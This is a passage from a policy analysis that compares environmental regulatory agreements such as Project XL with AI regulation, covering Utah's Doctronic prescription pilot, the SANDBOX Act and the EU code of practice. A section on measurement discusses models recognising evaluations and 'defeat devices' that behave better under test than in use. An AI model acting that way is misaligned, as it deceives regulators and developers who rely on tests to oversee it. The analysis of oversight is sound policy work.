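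Utah did better with Legion. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion to secure doctors' agreement with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Patients who show signs of suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy go straight to a human clinician.

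If doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (three divided by 250, a common rule of thumb for 95 per cent confidence). Doctors would also learn little about blood thinners from 250 renewals of cholesterol pills. The office has since dealt with this second problem by changing Doctronic's terms. Each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can move to the lighter review, and the office must still approve the move.

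### What the first results showed

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic itself rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

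The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect the main safety figures first and data on health and costs later. That order is sensible for safety, but the state could then decide whether to relax the doctors' checks before knowing whether the service was helping anyone.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's slides for the state's medical board, added that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that the system tended to be too cautious. This comparison is much better than an agreement rate alone. If two doctors reviewing the same case disagree 5 per cent of the time, an AI that disagrees with them 5 per cent of the time is doing about as well as a colleague. But agreement can't reveal a danger that everyone misses, such as a failing kidney documented only in a record nobody has retrieved.

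### The medical board asks for a suspension

The doctors and physician assistants on Utah's licensing board were the sharpest critics. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending the Doctronic programme. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. Patients who keep renewing without one might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

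The timing supports the complaint about consultation. The parties signed in October 2025 and the programme went live in December (Deseret News, 2026), but the state didn't announce it until 6 January. Doctronic's proposal had even described the pilot as a chance for the medical board to learn and make suitable policies.

The next day, the office and the licensing division refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they said that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and the office and the division reminded them that the board was supposed to make such recommendations in public meetings. But they invited the board to look at the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

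Doctors' approval of each renewal was a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, but it did less to address the board's wider worry because the plan was to remove that approval later. A board working group now meets the office regularly, though its role is still advisory.

The reply also denied that the state promotes any private company, but the Utah Department of Commerce's January press release was titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Officials who publicly call a partnership groundbreaking have a reason to want it to succeed, as EPA's staff did in the early days of XL, though the headline isn't evidence of regulatory capture.

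### How much does the AI need to know about a patient?

Critics had also objected that Doctronic didn't have to obtain a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 sets out three options. The office could require Doctronic either to obtain the record or to see the patient in a free telehealth appointment, require it to recommend those steps but let patients decline, or change nothing. The office chose to let patients decline, provided that Doctronic recorded their reasons.

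The office's main argument was that Doctronic's information would be "comparable to, rather than substantially worse than" what several existing services use. Many American prescriptions are already based on limited information. A Utah pharmacist, for example, can sometimes give a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

That is a low bar. The memorandum concedes that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can see and question the patient, and that a full record matters most for long-term illness. It also relies on Doctronic's list leaving out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but proposes that patients taking any of four drugs still on the list, three of which affect blood clotting, should have laboratory results on file.

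The office's argument about access also has a gap. The office feared that a strict rule would shut out people with no regular doctor, perhaps 22 per cent of Utah adults. But the strict option let those people have a free telehealth appointment instead, so it would have excluded only patients who refused the appointment or couldn't manage one.

There is still a case for easier renewals, because some people would otherwise stop taking their medicine. Whether the waiver helps overall depends on who uses it. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 1,000 people use the service, and that 200 of them would otherwise have run out of medicine, with a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. The service prevents ten cases of harm. The other 800 would have seen a doctor, and in 1 per cent of them the doctor would have caught a serious problem that the AI misses, so the service causes eight cases.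 If only 100 users would have run out, it prevents five cases and causes nine. According to the memorandum, the office doesn't know what kinds of patients choose the service. Doctronic could ask each patient what they would have done without it.

The memorandum was tougher on liability. The agreement left patients' legal remedies intact, yet Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It also proposed tighter checks on several riskier drugs and the removal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and is no longer on Doctronic's list.

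Nolla's agreement closes the same loophole from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and required it to show its terms to the office before launch. The complaints about one pilot therefore led to better terms in the next.

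### How Utah compares with Project XL

| | Project XL | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No statute of its own | A statute, but only for state rules |
| Baseline | Disputed until 1997, then mainly current performance | Chosen case by case |
| Test for approval | Better results than current and expected rules | Potential benefits that "may outweigh" the risks |
| Public participation | A stakeholder group that the company organised | No seat for patients or the public in the statute; experts and licensing boards advise |
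| Outside checks | Mostly regulators | Office audits; the newest agreements add outside evaluators |
| Time limit | Five years for Intel, then renewal | One year, with up to two extensions |
| Lessons for general rules | Some ideas entered national rules | Yearly report to the legislature with proposed laws |

Utah's statute corrects XL's oldest fault by making clear to companies that the state has the power to grant the waiver. The office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. But the state can't waive federal law, which also doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's pilot goes ahead partly because the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. EPA's first plan for XL also relied on a regulator choosing not to act, a choice that a later administration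 could reverse.

Utah's short term is another improvement, because a company loses its waiver if the office does nothing. The livestock farms kept their protection for as long as EPA failed to finish its work. Doctronic's first term ran only to October 2026, and continuing past that date required a new decision.

Utah's test for approval is weaker than XL's, which always required a waiver to leave the public better protected. Utah's law lets the office accept more risk in return for convenience, lower costs or wider access. This can be a reasonable trade, particularly in a rural county without a doctor. But the people who gain from quicker refills may not be the people harmed by a missed side effect. XL at least had a rule against shifting risk from one group to another.

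Utah also repeats XL's weakness on participation, in a different form. The office consults doctors and academics, but patients take no part in the negotiations, and the statute doesn't require a public comment period before the parties sign. Utah does publish the signed agreements, including the list of drugs, and it expects companies to report publicly every quarter on how often doctors disagreed with the AI. An outsider can learn far more about Doctronic's deal than about the White House's testing framework.

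Utah's checks are improving. Doctronic supplied its own reports, and its own doctors made some of the observations in them. Utah announced outside evaluators alongside the October pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla may share de-identified patient data with auditors the office has vetted. Vetting should keep out incompetent firms, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that the state should also assign the auditor and control the fee.

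It is too early to judge how well lessons from the agreements reach general law. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, with the office's support, and companies without an agreement can use its standards. EPA wanted this kind of transfer from XL. But the legislature passed the law only about three months after ElizaChat signed, so the office's wider research on AI and mental health probably contributed more than the pilot did. Evidence from Doctronic would be more useful if the office published it before deciding on a permanent rule. The office may struggle to give each pilot that much attention, since it asked the medical board in its slides for help with about 40 new proposals.

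### The federal bill and Europe's alternative

Other governments are interested in the model. *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, by Polsinelli, a law firm that advises companies, notes that Texas has a similar framework and suggests that both could satisfy the Trump administration's demand for "minimally burdensome" regulation.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal version in September 2025. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations for two years, renewable up to four times for a total of ten years. A company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers' finances, explain how it would manage them, and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Each year, the White House office would recommend rule changes to Congress based on the waivers.

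In Utah, a waiver takes effect only if the head of the responsible agency signs it. Under the Cruz bill, by contrast, an agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension, and the White House would treat silence as consent. An understaffed agency could therefore end up waiving a safety rule for a product by missing a deadline. A company could also appeal a refusal, and the White House could overrule the agency. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would treat Americans as test subjects.

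The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The European Union's AI Act uses the word "sandbox" for something more limited. It requires member states to set up programmes in which a regulator guides a company in developing a system that meets the rules. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't face fines under the Act for mistakes made during the programme, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. Afterwards, it gets a report that can help it demonstrate compliance. Utah's programme, by contrast, lets a company operate without meeting a rule for up to three years.

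## Where does the comparison between pollution and AI fail?

The comparison is weakest on measurement, because an inspector can measure what leaves a chimney but nobody can yet measure an AI model's risk directly. AI products also change faster than factories, some of the harms people fear from them are irreversible, and AI often has no detailed rules for a deal to improve on. These differences mostly make firm-specific agreements less attractive for AI than for pollution, though the small number of frontier developers is a real argument for them.

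### Measuring risk instead of tons

A factory emits a definite amount of solvent vapour each year, even if the company reports it wrongly, but an AI model has no equivalent figure. Evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, then estimate the risk from the results. Rare failures are easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, while a billion tasks for customers would produce about 1,000 failures.

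Regulators can count some things related to risk, such as the computing power ("compute") a developer uses. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes compute permits modelled on carbon markets, but concedes that "Compute is not harm". Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Limiting compute is a bit like limiting how much coal a plant burns without measuring its emissions.

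Another problem with tests of behaviour is that models increasingly show signs of recognising them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra had in September, according to OpenAI's system card, its published account of the model's tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment research blog that recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. This makes a good result less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model will behave worse at work than in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

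According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) applies the legal term for such software, "defeat device", to AI systems that secretly behave better under evaluation than in use.

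Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, but Ferrara argues that a model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A developer could therefore hand over a model in good faith, and the same test result could mislead both the company and the regulator. Repeating the test, which worked well in Gujarat, might not help, because the model could recognise the second test too. Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars on the road. The equivalent for AI is to check what models do in real use.

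Ferrara would borrow several parts of emissions enforcement. Regulators would compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, companies would be liable without proof of fault for defeat devices they built, and third parties could bring claims. Ferrara leaves open how the law should treat a defeat device that nobody built.

A week after EPA accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices, it announced that it would start screening for them. A deal that fixed the tests for several years would make such a quick response harder. Poor measurement is therefore a reason not to offer companies lighter treatment in return for good test results. It is safer for a regulator to ask for things it can verify, as Denmark did with its lists of energy improvements.

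### What would count as an improvement?

Project XL's participants argued for years about the baseline, but they had detailed limits on each pollutant to start from. Frontier AI developers in the United States face few rules of that kind. California and New York require them to publish safety frameworks but largely let them decide what the frameworks promise. Regulators therefore have few limits to waive, and a developer's promise to be "safer" means little until someone defines the baseline.

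| Possible baseline | What the developer would promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its previous model | The new model is no riskier than the last | Small increases add up, and the first model may not have been safe |
| Best current practice | Its safeguards match the best in the industry | The whole industry's safeguards may be inadequate |
| A written risk threshold | Risk stays below a stated level, or the developer adds specified safeguards | Someone has to choose the level and measure the risk |

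The EU's code of practice uses a version of each. Signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also have to define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier would require. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This comparison relies on benchmark scores and on features such as the model's architecture. Developers usually have that information only about their own models, so the baseline is often an earlier model from the same company.

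Comparing a model with its predecessor can hide a growing danger. Suppose two models' safeguards each block 99 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, but the newer model's help is three times as likely to make an attack succeed. The safeguards score the same, but the danger from the requests that get through has tripled. Also, if each model could be 5 per cent riskier than the last and still count as similar, risk could double after about 15 releases. Comparing every model with one fixed reference model would prevent this gradual drift.

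A standard based on best current practice rises as the industry learns. But it also gives developers a reason not to improve too quickly, since each improvement could become a requirement for everyone. To avoid that, companies may even agree not to compete on improvements, as German carmakers did with cleaner diesel exhaust.

A written threshold is probably the best baseline for a firm-specific deal, because it stays the same even if the company's next model is riskier. But the EU code lets each signatory define its own tiers. A regulator negotiating with one company could insist on setting the threshold itself, or at least on approving any change.

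The code also has a test similar to XL's requirement of superior environmental performance. Under the code, if a developer can show "equal or superior" safety by more efficient means, others should consider adopting those means. This works better than a bare promise to improve because the code describes the ordinary measures in detail, so the alternative can be compared with them.

Deals are less attractive for frontier models for now because there is no regulatory baseline, although negotiating a deal may be the quickest way to get one where legislators won't act. The missing baseline matters less for narrow products. Utah, for example, knew which medical licensing rules it was relaxing for Doctronic.

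### Agreements that outlast the product

Rapid changes in Intel's manufacturing processes were one reason for its XL deal. The deal's site-wide caps still made sense after each change because a ton of solvent vapour remained a valid measure of pollution. AI has no comparable total to cap.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. These were an average of 25 days apart. At that pace, a five-year agreement like Intel's would cover more than 70 releases or updates, and about 20 more would come out during a negotiation as long as Intel's, which took 17 months.

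Outside evaluators already work to very short deadlines. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. If an agreement required officials to negotiate new terms after each such report, they would have less than a week to do so before release.

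Proposed review periods are much longer. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in "very rare and exceptional cases". Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, would update the criteria for certifying safe AI services every six or twelve months. A fixed date is useful as a backstop because it gives companies some predictability, but two years would cover nearly 30 releases at OpenAI's recent pace. An agreement would also need to reopen when something important happens, for example when:

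- a new model reaches a higher risk tier than any of the developer's earlier ones
- the developer has a serious incident
- the developer wants to weaken a safeguard or change a risk threshold
- an outside evaluator finds that a promised control doesn't work

The EU code already requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. A regulator could schedule the next review before that date.

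The clause also has to set the terms that apply while the parties negotiate. If the old terms continue, the company can gain by stalling, much as the livestock farms gained from EPA's delay. A better default would restrict the new model to testers until the parties agree. In return, the company could reasonably ask the regulator to respond within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, so that officials couldn't block a product just by not answering.

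Some duties, such as watching for sabotage by insiders, still make sense when the next model arrives, which is partly why Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend regulating the company rather than each model. The speed of AI development therefore makes detailed, model-by-model deals less attractive. But two parties can amend a contract faster than a legislature can amend a law, so agreements with proper reopening clauses have an advantage over legislation.

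### Harm that money can't repair

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. It also had to put about $2.9 billion into a trust that would "fully remediate" the excess nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Volkswagen (VW) Settlement*. If a car emits an extra ton, paying to replace an old diesel engine can prevent a ton elsewhere.

That kind of offset can't heal people who have already breathed the pollution, so the contrast with AI is less sharp than it first looks. But some feared AI harms have no offset at all. A developer can't recall a model once thieves have copied its weights, and no payment could reverse a pandemic started with a model's help. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes AI risks ranging from higher electricity bills to human extinction.

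Fines also deter less when the possible damage exceeds the company's value. If a developer worth $500 billion could cause $5 trillion of damage, it could lose at most a tenth of what others would lose. Frazier (2024) suggests in *Building an AI Superfund* that governments prepare for AI disasters with a law modelled on Vermont's, which makes fossil fuel companies contribute to the cost of climate change. A fund would help victims when money can partly repair the harm. For the worst cases, an agreement has to apply before a model is released and state which test results would stop the release.

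Many of the people an AI failure could harm also live far from anyone negotiating the agreement. Intel's neighbours could come to a meeting in Chandler, and local officials could see the plant. A model built in San Francisco could fail and hurt people in Jakarta, who have no vote in California and no part in the company's talks with the US government. Governments usually address environmental harm on that scale through treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, rather than through agreements with single factories.

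Firm-specific deals are a poor choice for catastrophic risks if they rely on penalties after harm occurs or if only one government negotiates them. A waiver for one health app is closer to the environmental cases, because the app's patients are mostly in the state that granted the waiver, and the state can end the waiver if they start to suffer.

### A handful of developers

EPA regulated too many plants to negotiate with each one separately, and it could cover thousands of livestock farms only by giving them all the same terms. Frontier AI has far fewer developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and the experts who led work on the EU code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 developers.

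Firm-specific agreements are more attractive for frontier AI than they ever were for pollution because so few companies are involved. Agreements with 15 developers would be affordable, costing about $7 million at XL's average transaction cost of $460,000. Even if AI deals cost ten times as much, the total would be modest compared with the cost of a single frontier system, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Officials could also get to know each company well and address problems that a uniform rule might miss, for example by asking one company for better protection against theft and another for better monitoring of its agents.

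But having few developers also makes it easier to regulate them all by law. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves favour a statute, which would apply to companies above a certain threshold, such as a level of spending on AI research. Officials could then supervise each company closely without negotiating its basic duties. One company among ten also has far more bargaining power than one farm among thousands, because the regulator can't easily do without its cooperation.

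Many more companies deploy AI than develop frontier models. Deployers build the models into medical apps, hiring tools and customer services, and their choices affect the risk. A system's abilities depend partly on the software around the model and the computing power available to run it, so a deal with the developer can't cover everything. Utah's AI office, which deals with deployers, has already asked the medical board for help with its new proposals.

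The number of developers may not stay small. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that level within a few years, and urged the Commission to reserve the strictest duties for the most advanced ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that preserving bottlenecks in AI development, which a regulator might do to keep the industry small and manageable, could concentrate the industry artificially and create opportunities for regulatory capture.

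### What other writers would borrow

Writers who apply environmental policy to AI disagree about which part of it to copy. Ferrara wants tougher testing and liability. The World Economic Forum article proposes that governments auction permits and spend some of the revenue on auditors, including in countries that have none, though it notes that carbon markets suffered from too many permits and questionable offsets. Arbel prefers rewards, partly because mandates had little political support in Washington when he wrote in April 2026. All three propose general tools rather than separate deals with each company.

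Sources also disagree about how well environmental policy has worked. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast* (2025) treats climate governance as a useful model of flexible regulation, but warns of its loopholes and gridlock. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* points out that plastic production keeps growing despite regulation. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that people have neglected the regulation of chemicals and radiation, including the science of measuring those hazards. That measurement science may be the most useful thing to borrow, because no one can measure AI risk well. Ellen P. Goodman, in the journal *Critical AI*, compares the pollution analogy with analogies to nuclear weapons, consumer products and medicines, and expects AI law to draw on many precedents without committing to one.

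Unlike any negotiated deal, Arbel's proposed tax credit for customers who buy certified AI services could influence foreign developers that would never sign an agreement with an American regulator. American incentives for energy efficiency similarly led manufacturers abroad to redesign their appliances. His case for public recognition is weaker. He cites a federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages, but the programme admits workplaces that already have good safety records, so the difference does not show that recognition made them safer. EPA made the same mistake with Performance Track.
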